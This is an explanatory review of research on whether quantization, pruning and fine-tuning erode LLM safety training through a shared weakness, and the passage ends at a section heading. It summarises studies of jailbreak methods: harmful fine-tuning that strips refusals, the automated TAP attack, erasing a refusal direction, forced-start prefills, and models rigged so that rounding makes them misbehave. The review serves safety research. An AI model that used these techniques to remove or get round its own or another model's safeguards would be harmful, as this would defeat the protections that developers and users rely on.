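# Do compression and fine-tuning remove safety training through the same weakness?

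## What do compression and fine-tuning change in a safety-trained model?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and what it writes depends on its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Developers usually give chat models safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests. Compression and fine-tuning are routine operations that can later weaken this behaviour. Compression makes the finished model smaller. Quantization does this by rounding each weight to one of a small set of values, so that it can be stored with fewer bits, and pruning does it by setting some weights to zero or removing them. Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on new examples. These may show compliance with harmful requests ("harmful" fine-tuning) or be unrelated to harm ("benign" fine-tuning), and either kind can make the model refuse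 less often.

According to the shared-fragility hypothesis, safety training leaves a weak mechanism in the model, and compression and fine-tuning both remove the training's effects by disturbing that mechanism. If that is right, a defence against one should give some protection against the other.

The question matters in practice because people often run a different model from the one the developer tested. Kaya (2026) notes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that chat models on laptops and phones are usually 4-bit copies, about a quarter of the original's size and often made by third parties. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) finds that one such third party, lmstudio-community, had the largest share of downloads of recent models (16.4%) on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. *The ATOM Report*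 (2026) finds that re-uploads for local use are especially common for small, popular models.

These copies also differ from one another. In *EvoCache*, Wang and Buyya (2026) audited the 1,000 most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a file format for running models locally. Of the 100 most popular models, 61 were available from at least two publishers. When different publishers offered the same model in the same quantization format, their copies had no identical file in 98.1% of cases. Some of the differences are only in the packaging, but in 23 of 42 pairs compared in detail, the publishers had used different compression settings, so the rounded weights differed too.

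### How safety training produces refusal

A model fresh from pretraining has learned to continue text, and it will often continue a harmful request with an answer. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects pairs of a request $x$ and a desired reply $y$, and adjusts the weights so that each token of the reply becomes more probable given the tokens before it. In symbols, training lowers the loss

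$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but training only on refusals can make it refuse harmless ones too. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) reports that of five models trained only on refusals, three were refusing more than 80% of harmless requests within ten training steps, and the other two within thirty. Developers therefore mix in helpful answers to harmless requests.

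Many add a round of preference training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same request and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) builds these pairs from the model's own output. The model answers each harmful request three times, and if it refuses at least once and complies at least once, a refusal becomes the preferred reply. Reinforcement learning needs no fixed target. The model writes replies, a scorer rates them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to Qwen3-4B, a chat model with 4 billion parameters.

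Safety training produces rather uniform refusals. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) observes that many replies in public safety datasets follow one template, an apology and then "I can't". In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) report that Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older model that much of this research uses, began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

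### How researchers score refusal

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR). Depending on the scorer, this is either the share of harmful test requests that the model does not refuse or the share that it fulfils.

The simplest scorer is a list of refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", and any reply without one counts as a success for the attacker. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes a mistake this caused. Asked for a scientific-sounding article linking vaccines to autism, the model wrote one concluding that no link exists, and the list scored it as harmful. Another scorer is a safety classifier, a model trained on replies labeled for harm. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a recent family of open models, uses one named WildGuard. A third is a judge model, a general chat model that receives the request, the reply and a written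 rubric.

Different scorers can give very different results for the same text. Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, on ten harmful examples. OpenAI's moderation classifier, which mainly detects toxic or explicit language, flagged 10.3% of the model's replies, while the keyword list flagged 77.0% and a GPT-4 judge flagged 88.8%. After one pass of benign fine-tuning, the keyword list flagged more replies than the judge did, 44.6% compared with 31.8%.

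Compression results also depend on how ASR is measured. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) rounded both the weights and the intermediate values of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 4 bits. ASR rose by 15 points when measured with the HarmBench classifier, 29 with the Llama Guard 3 classifier and 28 with refusal phrases.

Comparisons with human labels show that some of the error comes from the automated scorers. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), a GPT-4 judge agreed with human annotators on 92% of 100 replies, and a keyword list agreed with them on 62%. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, checked four scorers against 596 human labels. The HarmBench classifier caught 97% of the harmful replies but also flagged some harmless ones, while three small judge models caught only between 6% and 65%. Schwinn and colleagues (2026),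 in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found that the accuracy of four common safety judges could fall close to chance on the output of models under attack.

ASRs from studies that use different scorers are therefore hard to compare. Comparing the original and changed models within one study, under one scorer, is safer, but even then the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

Some experiments use a forced start, or prefill, in which the tester writes the first tokens of a compliant reply and the model continues from there. Keyword lists don't work here, because the tester has already written the part of the reply where a refusal phrase would appear. Kaya instead used a judge model, which flagged 21.1% of one model's forced-start replies as harmful, while human labelers flagged 38.3%. Much of that gap came from replies that the length limit cut off just as they began to comply.

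### One notation for both changes

Compression and fine-tuning both change a model's weights from $W$ to $W + D$, but they produce $D$ in different ways and give it different structure.

In quantization, $D$ is the rounding error. The software divides each weight matrix into small groups, often of 64 weights, and rounds each weight to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced values spanning its group's range. Four bits allow sixteen values, so if the weights in a group run from −0.7 to 0.8, the step between values is 0.1. Weights of 0.34 and 0.26 both become 0.3, with errors of −0.04 and +0.04. No error exceeds half a step, or 0.05. With 8 bits, the same range holds 256 values and the largest possible error is one-seventeenth as large.

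The effect of rounding errors depends on the input. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies these two weights by two inputs and adds the results. With inputs 1 and 1, the output is 0.60 both before and after rounding because the errors cancel. With inputs 1 and −1, rounding changes the output from 0.08 to zero. Similarly, a compressed model can give the same answers as before on most text but lose a distinction that few inputs require.

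The grid's scale and offset take up space as well, so a "4-bit" model uses somewhat more than 4 bits per weight. Kaya's figures for the common formats are these:

| Format | How it picks the values | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, groups of 64 | nearest grid value | 8.50 |
| 4-bit, groups of 32 | nearest grid value, finer grouping | 5.00 |
| 4-bit, groups of 64 | nearest grid value | 4.50 |
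| AWQ, GPTQ | calibration data | 4.50 |
| MXFP4 | nearest value on a 4-bit floating-point scale | 4.25 |
| Q4_K_M (GGUF) | mixed scheme of the program llama.cpp | 5.00 |

Calibration data are example texts that a compression method runs through the original model. AWQ and GPTQ use them to choose rounded weights that keep each layer's output on those texts close to the original. Activations are the intermediate values that the network computes for each input. W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W4A4 means 4 bits for both. With W4A4, $D$ captures only part of the disturbance, because rounding the activations adds further errors.

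Pruning sets selected weights to zero, so $D$ equals $-W$ at those positions and zero everywhere else. Removing the weight 0.26 from the example gives a $D$ of −0.26 at that position, more than six times the rounding error, and leaves the neighbouring weight unchanged. Wanda, a widely used pruning method, also relies on calibration data. It multiplies the size of each weight by the usual strength of its input and removes the weights with the lowest products.

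In fine-tuning $D$ is the sum of many small steps. Each step computes the gradient of the loss $L$ on a few new examples and moves the weights a short way downhill, so with plain gradient descent at step size $\eta$

$$D = -\eta\,(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_T),$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$. Safety training works by the same rule. The weights $W$ are themselves the pretrained weights plus an earlier sum of steps, and a fairly small one according to Liu and colleagues. That is one reason to suspect that a second small change could undo it.

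LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs less memory, restricts $D$ to the product of two thin matrices, $D = BA$. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, or 16.8 million entries, a LoRA of rank 16 trains only 131,072 numbers. QLoRA trains a LoRA on top of a quantized model, so the result is $W$ plus the rounding error from quantization plus $BA$.

### Aimed and unaimed changes

Fine-tuning sets $D$ to lower a loss on data. If the data show compliance with harmful requests, every step trains the model to comply rather than refuse. Plain rounding sets $D$ by moving each weight to the nearest grid value, without measuring the model's behaviour. Two changes of equal size can therefore have very different effects. In the example above, the rounding error (−0.04, +0.04) left the output for inputs 1 and 1 unchanged, but a training step of (+0.04, +0.04), which has the same length, raises that output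 by 0.08.

Several cases lie in between. Benign fine-tuning uses no harmful requests in its loss, so any damage to refusal is a side effect, as it is in compression. This makes benign fine-tuning the fairer comparison for the shared-fragility hypothesis. Calibrated compression accounts for what the layers compute, but only on its sample texts. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) points out that the reconstruction error used in this calibration does not measure whether the model still behaves safely. An attacker can also prepare a model so that ordinary rounding makes it misbehave, in which case the changes from rounding are deliberate, like those from training.

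### Three versions of the shared-fragility hypothesis

"Safety training is fragile" can mean at least three things, and they lead to different predictions.

On the shallow-decision version, refusal depends on the first few tokens of the reply and on one internal signal that makes the model more likely to produce them. Qi, Panda and colleagues argued for the role of the tokens. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) identified the signal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They averaged a model's activations over harmful requests and subtracted the average over harmless ones to get a refusal direction $r$. In 13 chat models, erasing the component along $r$ stopped the model from refusing, and adding $r$ made it refuse harmless requests. "One signal" is probably an oversimplification, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct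 directions for different kinds of refusal, though steering along them has much the same effect. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) attributes the damage from benign fine-tuning to a narrow pathway from recognising harm to refusing.

If this version is right, compression and fine-tuning should both weaken the signal along $r$ and lower the probability of an opening such as "I cannot", while changing the rest of the reply much less. Safety training that also teaches the model to recover from a bad opening should then help against both.

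In the few-weights version, the weakness lies in a small set of weights. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, scored the weights of Llama-2 chat models and marked about 3% as important for refusal but not for ordinary tasks. If so, compression should reduce safety to the extent that $D$ falls on these safety-critical weights, and keeping them at 16 bits should prevent most of the loss. Calibrating on ordinary text would be especially risky, because weights that serve only refusal appear unimportant on that text. The damaging updates in fine-tuning should fall on the same weights, and freezing them should preserve refusal.

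In the narrow-basin version, refusal survives only close to the original weights, whatever the direction of the change. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, added a random direction $d$ to the weights in growing amounts and measured ASR at $W + \alpha d$. ASR stayed flat for small $\alpha$ and then jumped almost like a step. They call the flat region the safety basin and describe harmful fine-tuning as dragging the model out of it. In the strict form of this version, only the size of $D$ matters. Eight-bit rounding should do no harm, coarser rounding should do great harm but only past some threshold, and random noise should do as much harm as a fine-tuning update of the same size. A looser form lets the basin be narrower in some directions than in others. The measurements are compatible with this, since both Peng and colleagues and the formal definition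 in *AsFT* (2025) describe the basin along random directions, and a fine-tuning update is not random. But the more the basin's width varies by direction, the less we can infer about a model's tolerance for training from its tolerance for rounding.

All three versions could be true at once, for instance if a few weights produce the refusal direction. They could also all be false, because fine-tuning may remove refusal by rewarding compliance in the training data, while compression may shift it by accident, in a way that depends on the model and the format. If any of the three is true, a compressed model that changes at all should refuse less, so a 4-bit copy that refuses more often than its original would be hard to explain under any of them.

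## How much safety does each one remove?

Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can remove nearly all of a model's refusals. Ordinary 4-bit quantization usually changes the refusal rate by a few percentage points, and sometimes raises it. But benign fine-tuning with well-chosen settings removes very little safety, while rounding to 2 or 3 bits, some 4-bit formats and heavy pruning can remove a lot.

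### Losses from fine-tuning

The best-known result is still the 2023 one for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qi, Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge, which rated 1.8% of the original model's replies as harmful, compared with 88.8% after training on the ten harmful examples and 31.8% after benign training. Hosted models were still easy to change two years later. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) describes removing refusals from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in less than an hour, including ten minutes of engineering time.

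How much safety a model loses in benign training depends heavily on the training settings. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama chat models, mainly Llama-2-7B-Chat, on Dolly, a set of about 14,400 everyday instructions with answers. With unfavourable settings, the model had an ASR of 16.0%. The team then varied the learning rate (the length of each training step), the batch size (how many examples each step averages over), the number of batches accumulated before each update, and the number of passes through the data. Better settings lowered ASR to 4.6% with similar utility.

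Because a gentler setting might teach the model less, Kim and colleagues trained the slower runs for longer. In one comparison, a lower learning rate cut ASR from 15.6% to 8.6% while utility stayed level or improved. They also kept a running average of the weights during training, which stays closer to the original model than the latest weights do, and this reduced ASR to about 3%. They attribute the loss of safety to small batches and large steps moving the model out of its safety basin, which would fit the narrow-basin version of the hypothesis.

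The choice of dataset made at least as much difference. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, another popular instruction set, gave an ASR of 18.5%. ORCA gave 0.0% with 15,000 examples and 0.2% with 50,000, and the models trained on it scored higher on ordinary instructions than the one trained on Dolly. Kim and colleagues found that ORCA resembles safety data slightly more than the other two sets do, but the similarity was only 0.013 out of a maximum of 1, and they doubt it explains the result.

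These ASRs come from checking responses against a list of refusal phrases, which can overcount successful attacks after benign training, so the real safety losses may be even smaller. These results don't carry over to harmful fine-tuning, which Kim and colleagues did not test. Better settings there might only teach the model to comply more effectively.

### One study of both changes

*Fine-Tuning, Quantization, and LLMs* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested both compressed and fine-tuned models with the same attack, so its results for the two can be compared. The study used an automated method called TAP on 50 harmful requests. An attacker model, GPT-4o, writes a jailbreak prompt (one designed to get around refusal), reads the target's reply and revises the prompt until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. GPT-4o also judges whether the attack has worked. This is a much harder test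 than sending the bare request, and even the original Llama models failed it about half the time or more.

| Original model | Original ASR (%) | 8-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64 | 38 | 42 | 86 | 100, 100 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 62 | 44 | 50 | 96 | 68, 100, 100, 100 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 48 | 60 | 50 | 90 | 60, 98 |

In these figures, fine-tuning harms safety far more than 4-bit rounding, which even seems to improve it. Both results are less straightforward than they appear.

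Kumar and colleagues downloaded eleven fine-tuned models from Hugging Face rather than fine-tuning their own, so the training varies from model to model. Three were built from Qwen2, Mistral and MPT models on which the attack already succeeded 98% to 100% of the time, which left almost no room to measure a loss of safety (the table above omits them). In the Llama-2 row, the 60% is for Code Llama, which was built from the plain Llama-2-7B and not the safety-trained chat version, and the 98% is for a model built from Code Llama. That leaves six models. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on five of them, including one from the Dolphin series, whose developer filters refusals out of the training data. On the sixth, which specialises in writing database queries, the success rate rose only from 62% to 68%, a difference of three requests.

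The 8-bit column reveals a problem with the quantization results. Eight-bit rounding barely changes a model. Kaya found that it altered the judge's verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts, with no clear net shift towards compliance or refusal. Yet the 8-bit copies that Kumar and colleagues tested moved by −26, −18 and +12 points. Rounding is unlikely to have caused these changes. The test used 50 requests and an attacker that writes new prompts in every run, so chance can produce large differences. The quantized copies were also in the GGUF format, so they may have run in different software from the originals.

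The changes at 4 bits (−22, −12 and +2 points) fall within the same range, so they are weak evidence for the paper's suggestion that moderate quantization might make a model more robust. The 2-bit results are more convincing because all three models became easier to attack, by 22, 34 and 42 points.

Later authors have sometimes drawn more from the study than it supports. In the revised version of September 2024, Kumar and colleagues describe the effects of quantization as variable, but the survey *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024) cites the study as showing that fine-tuning and quantization both notably reduce resistance to jailbreaks.

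### Audits of quantized models

Other studies have compared many compressed models with their originals, without any further training. An early one, *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024), used three 13-billion-parameter models and a benchmark covering eight areas, including toxicity, privacy, fairness and ethics. At 4 bits, Llama-2-13B-Chat scored no more than 5 points below the original in any area. Its ethics score, which measures whether a model recognises immoral actions, rose from 54.1 to 76.3 with GPTQ.

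At 3 bits, the model compressed with the same method lost about 50 points on toxicity. It answered 80% of the toxicity prompts, compared with 10% to 60% for higher-precision versions, and ignored the instruction to avoid toxic content. Hong and colleagues found that it also followed instructions poorly in general, so a specific loss of safety training is only one possible explanation.

In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 1,067 questions that a model should probably decline. A judge model rated 93.1% of its replies safe. After quantization with three 4-bit methods, the percentages were 93.3%, 89.5% and 84.4%. For a copy of the model with its refusal direction deliberately erased, the percentage was 63.3%. The worst 4-bit method therefore reduced the percentage of safe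 replies by less than a third as much as deliberate removal did.

No method was best on both models. QUIK, which keeps some influential weights at higher precision, left Llama's safety intact but lowered Mistral-7B's safety score from 84.8% to 76.4%, the largest drop of any 4-bit method on that model. AWQ lowered Llama's score by more than three points and Mistral's by less than two. A later version of the study covers 66 quantized variants and, according to Kaya's summary, still finds no method consistently safest.

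The largest losses appear in Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*. This audit covers six models of up to about 7 billion parameters, with 51 combinations of model and format. The biggest change in refusal that the judge model found for each format was as follows:

| Format | Largest change in refusal (points, either direction) |
|---|---|
| Q8_0 (8-bit GGUF) | 2.6 |
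| Q5_K_M (5-bit GGUF) | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M (4-bit GGUF) | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S (3-bit GGUF) | 8.2 |
| Q2_K (2-bit GGUF) | 16.4 |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 51.4 |
| AWQ (4-bit) | 56.8 |

Three formats with nominally 4-bit weights thus had very different worst cases. Number of bits alone can't explain that.

The extreme cases call for some caution. Llama-3.2-1B lost 62 points of refusal under AWQ by another of the audit's scores, but its ordinary answers moved 8 points closer to the reference answers. Rounding should not improve a model that much, so the AWQ copy may have differed from the baseline in something besides its weights, such as the software or the prompt format, though the paper doesn't establish this. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, confirmed the classification of every dangerous case, so the replies probably did change.

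Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, reach a much milder conclusion about AWQ. They tested nine models from six families at three precisions and six sampling temperatures (how randomly the model picks each token). Six judge models rated about 322,000 replies. AWQ at 4 bits left ASR unchanged or lowered it in seven of the nine models. The clearest loss was in SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, where ASR rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. A small disturbance may do more damage to a model that only just refuses.

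It is therefore too strong to claim that quantization erodes safety in general, even though *Q-resafe* (2025) found a decline in safety with every quantizer it tested, including some that also train the model. Fine-tuning has a more consistent effect. None of the fine-tuned models that Kumar and colleagues tested had a lower attack success rate than its stated original. Quantized models can be more or less safe than their originals, which none of the three versions of the shared-fragility hypothesis predicts.

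Evidence on larger models is thin. The closest test, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, used eleven models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. It left the weights unchanged and rounded the key–value cache, the stored intermediate results that a model uses as it writes each new token. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose by only 3%. The precision at which refusal collapsed differed by four bits between model families. These results make it hard to assume that size alone protects a model, but they don't show how much refusal a 70-billion-parameter model loses when someone rounds its weights.

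### Pruning

Pruning at common rates changes a model much more than 4-bit rounding does. Hong and colleagues set two of every four neighbouring weights to zero, a pattern that some hardware can run faster. All three pruning methods they tried lowered scores by more than 5 points in at least three areas, whereas 8-bit quantization, which saves about as much memory, lowered them by less than 3 points in every area.

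For refusal specifically, the results depend on the model. von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, pruned half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with two methods, Wanda and SparseGPT. They express each score as a percentage of the original model's, so 100 means no loss:

| Model | Method | Knowledge | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AWQ, 4-bit | 99.8 | 87.4 | 98.0 |
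| Llama-3.1-8B | GPTQ, 4-bit | 99.9 | 81.2 | 84.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Wanda, 50% | 83.7 | 40.2 | 100.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SparseGPT, 50% | 85.5 | 47.5 | 100.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | AWQ, 4-bit | 99.0 | 95.4 | 93.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | GPTQ, 4-bit | 99.1 | 99.1 | 86.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Wanda, 50% | 90.4 | 79.2 | 76.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | SparseGPT, 50% | 93.4 | 76.5 | 78.3 |

Pruning cut Llama's reasoning score by more than half but left its safety score intact. Qwen kept most of its reasoning but lost over a fifth of its safety score. The safety score combines refusal of harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks and avoidance of needless refusals, so it differs from attack success rate (ASR). A model that refused more of everything could keep the same safety score, because refusing more harmful requests would offset the added needless refusals.

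When von Rad and colleagues pruned Qwen with the stricter two-in-four pattern, its reasoning score fell further, to about half the original, but its safety score was higher than with ordinary 50% pruning (89.3 compared with 76.7 for Wanda). Possibly a model that can barely follow instructions follows harmful ones badly too. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) also finds that the safety left after pruning varies with the model, and reports that refusal fails rapidly in very small ones.

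### Does compression harm safety more than capability?

Several of these results have encouraged the idea that compression removes safety first. In nine cases in Kadadekar's audit, refusal fell by at least 10 points while the quality of ordinary answers fell by no more than 2. Seven of the nine are among the eleven AWQ and GPTQ models. The 3-bit GPTQ model of Hong and colleagues lost 50 points on toxicity but only about 8 on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge.

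The pruned Llama model is a clear counterexample, and so are some quantized models. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) reports that a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B fulfilled 19.0% of the harmful requests in the benchmark SORRY-Bench, compared with 14.7% for the original. Its success rate on requests from ordinary users changed more, falling from 66.0% to 57.7%. On a test of willingness to go along with deception, the rate rose by 11 points, but on explicit and carefully written instructions the model lost only 1 point. Whether the model lost more safety or more capability therefore depends on which tests one compares.

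Compression seems to damage safety first largely because safety is being compared with knowledge. Multiple-choice knowledge scores hardly change at 4 bits, so almost any other ability looks fragile beside them. GPTQ cut Llama-3.1-8B's reasoning score to 81% of the original and its safety score to 84%, while knowledge stayed at 99.9%. Reasoning and refusal both require the model to generate text, where one changed token can change everything that follows, so refusal may be fragile for the same reason as reasoning.

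Across all 17 combinations of model and compression method, von Rad and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.04 between the capability a model kept and the safety it kept, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. Kadadekar compared quality and safety scores in 36 pairings, and in every pairing the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. Capability tests are therefore a poor check on whether a compressed model is still safe. But these figures do not support the stronger claim that safety training is the most fragile part of the model, which we would expect if the few-weights version of the hypothesis were true.

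### When a change in ASR is not a change in safety

The smaller model in *Jagged Robustness*, Qwen3-1.7B, shows the largest apparent loss of refusal at 4 bits, but many of its replies after rounding were incoherent. It fulfilled 56.7% of SORRY-Bench requests in its original form and 77.6% after 4-bit rounding. Over the same change, the share of incoherent replies rose from 3.1% to 42%, by a test that flags text in which more than 30% of three-word sequences are repeats. When asked for an insult, the rounded model repeated itself about "insinuating" and never produced one.

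The published rates allow a rough check on how much of the 21-point increase is real. Only 58% of the rounded model's replies were coherent, so at most 58% could be both coherent and compliant. For the original model, that figure was at least 53.6%, because 56.7% of its replies complied and 3.1% were incoherent. Coherent compliance therefore rose by at most 4.4 points, and the judge must have counted much incoherent text as compliance. The model's score on a programming test also fell from 41.5% to 9.2%, so general damage is the better description of what happened.

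A badly damaged model can also appear to keep its safety training if a scorer counts gibberish as safe because it contains nothing harmful. Kharinaev and colleagues avoided this by having five linguists label Llama's replies, with a separate category for errors. Compressing the model to 2 bits with QUIP# raised unsafe replies from 7.4% to 13.5% and errors from 0.7% to 6.3%. A 4-bit copy made with QUIK had 7.8% unsafe replies and no more errors than the original.

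Even when the text is coherent, the choice of scorer can affect the measured refusal rate more than compression does. Kadadekar scored Mistral-7B in the Q4_K_M format with a list of refusal phrases and with a judge model, and the two refusal rates differed by 65 points. That gap is more than twenty times the largest change measured with the judge in any Q4_K_M model. Agnihotri and colleagues ran a separate experiment on Qwen3-4B with a second judge and 426 SORRY-Bench prompts. The original model's measured compliance was 35.9%, compared with 14.7% in the first experiment, and the 4-bit copy's was 44.1%. Measured compliance rose after compression in both experiments, but the increase was about twice as large in the second.

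Random sampling can also change whether a model refuses, even when its weights stay the same. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models of about 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five random seeds each. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts produced a refusal in some runs and compliance in others. Prasad and Pal saw the same instability grow with temperature. In vulnerable models, the flip rate reached 53% at the highest setting, even where the average ASR changed only modestly. They found no general tendency for quantization and high temperature to make each other worse.

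Flips in both directions mostly cancel out when averaged over many prompts, but they make small differences between two models hard to interpret. The increase from 14.7% to 19.0% in Qwen3-4B is 13 replies out of 300. In the same experiment, the AWQ copy complied with 11 fewer requests than the original. Chance could explain either difference, but not a loss of safety as large as GPT-3.5 Turbo's after harmful fine-tuning.

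## Do both weaken the same decision to refuse?

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise that the request is harmful, decide not to comply as a result, and write an opening such as "I cannot". Damage to any of these steps can produce the same ASR, so a falling refusal rate doesn't show which step was damaged. The shallow-decision version of the hypothesis predicts that compression and fine-tuning both do their damage at or just before the opening words and leave recognition of harm largely intact.

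### How deep safety training reaches

Qi, Panda and colleagues call safety training shallow if it changes mainly the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply. To test the effect of the opening alone, they began with base models, which have had pretraining but no safety training. GPT-4 rated 68.6% of base Llama-2-7B's replies to harmful requests as harmful. The rate fell to 16.4% when the team started each reply with "I cannot" and let the model continue, and to 2.1% when they used "I apologize, but I cannot". For base Gemma-7B, the same two openings cut the rate from 85.4% to 8.7% and 1.0%. These models have already learned from pretraining that a text that opens with a refusal rarely goes on to comply. Safety training can therefore lower the rate of harmful replies just by making such openings likely.

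To find out whether real safety training takes this shortcut, the team compared chat models with their base models token by token. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each position $k$, both models received the request $x$ and the answer up to that point, $y_{<k}$, and the team measured how much their predictions for the next token $v$ differed:

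$$D_k = \sum_v p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}.$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two predictions are identical. In both the Llama pair and the Gemma pair, it was far higher at the first few positions than later. So once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model predicts the rest of it much as the base model would.

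If a model gave the first token of a harmful answer a probability of zero, but would write the rest with certainty once that token was there, the whole answer would have probability 0 × 1 = 0. The model would pass every ordinary test but fail as soon as someone supplied the first token. Llama-2-7B-Chat is less extreme. Its ASR was 42.1% with the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied, 51.5% with 10 and 57.0% with 40. Even after 40 tokens, 43% of the replies did not count as harmful, so "a few tokens deep" describes where most, but not all, of the effect lies.

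Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data. People who write example replies almost never write one that starts to comply and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal never produces the bad openings it could learn to recover from. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues propose another cause: the training signal weakens at later positions. They found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5 within twenty tokens.

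Some of this pattern may have little to do with safety. Bach and colleagues also counted the tokens to which the base model gave a higher probability than the chat model did. The count fell from 45 at the start of harmful replies to 35 later, but it also fell from 30 to 25 in replies to harmless instructions. Chat training of any kind seems to change openings most. The forced-start results are better evidence of a weakness in safety training, because they show what happens when a reply doesn't open with a refusal.

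### What fine-tuning does to the opening

Qi and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and tested it after every second gradient step. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

Fine-tuning works this quickly because its first steps mostly change the model's predictions for the opening tokens. The loss for each token is $-\log p$, so if the chat model gives a compliant opening token a probability of 0.001, the loss there is 6.9, whereas a later token with a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.7. The opening tokens also produced by far the largest gradients. When the team compared the fine-tuned model with the original on the fine-tuned model's own replies, the two models' predictions differed most at the first few positions.

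That alone does not prove that the change in the opening causes the loss of refusal. Any training that makes a model give a different kind of reply will show up most where the reply begins, since later tokens follow from earlier ones. Qi and colleagues therefore designed a fine-tuning loss that holds the first tokens near their original probabilities and leaves the rest almost free. It multiplies the usual gradient for the token at position $t$ by

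$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + \rho_t^{\,\beta_t}},$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability under the original model. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as training makes the token more likely. A larger $\beta_t$ makes it shrink faster. The team set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 from then on. If training has made a token ten times as likely, the weight is 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at the next four and 0.89 after that. Training can hardly push tokens two to five any further, while later ones go on learning at nearly full speed.

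The table gives ASR (%) after ordinary fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with this loss.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B-Chat, ordinary | Llama-2-7B-Chat, opening held | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, ordinary | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, opening held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 | 81.6 | 1.9 |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5 | 8.1 | 83.6 | 9.1 |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
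| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

The result for harmful examples is the strongest evidence that fine-tuning removes refusal by changing the opening of the answer. The models were trained on complete harmful answers, with little restraint after the fifth token, and still refused nearly everything. They may well have learned to continue a harmful answer once it has begun, which a test that doesn't begin the answer for them would miss. The rows for summaries and database queries show the same effect in benign training, at least for Llama. Gemma lost so little refusal in benign training that there was almost nothing to prevent. Holding the opening reduced utility only slightly in most cases, though Llama scored 37.4% on school mathematics with the opening held and 41.7% without.

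### Training the model to recover

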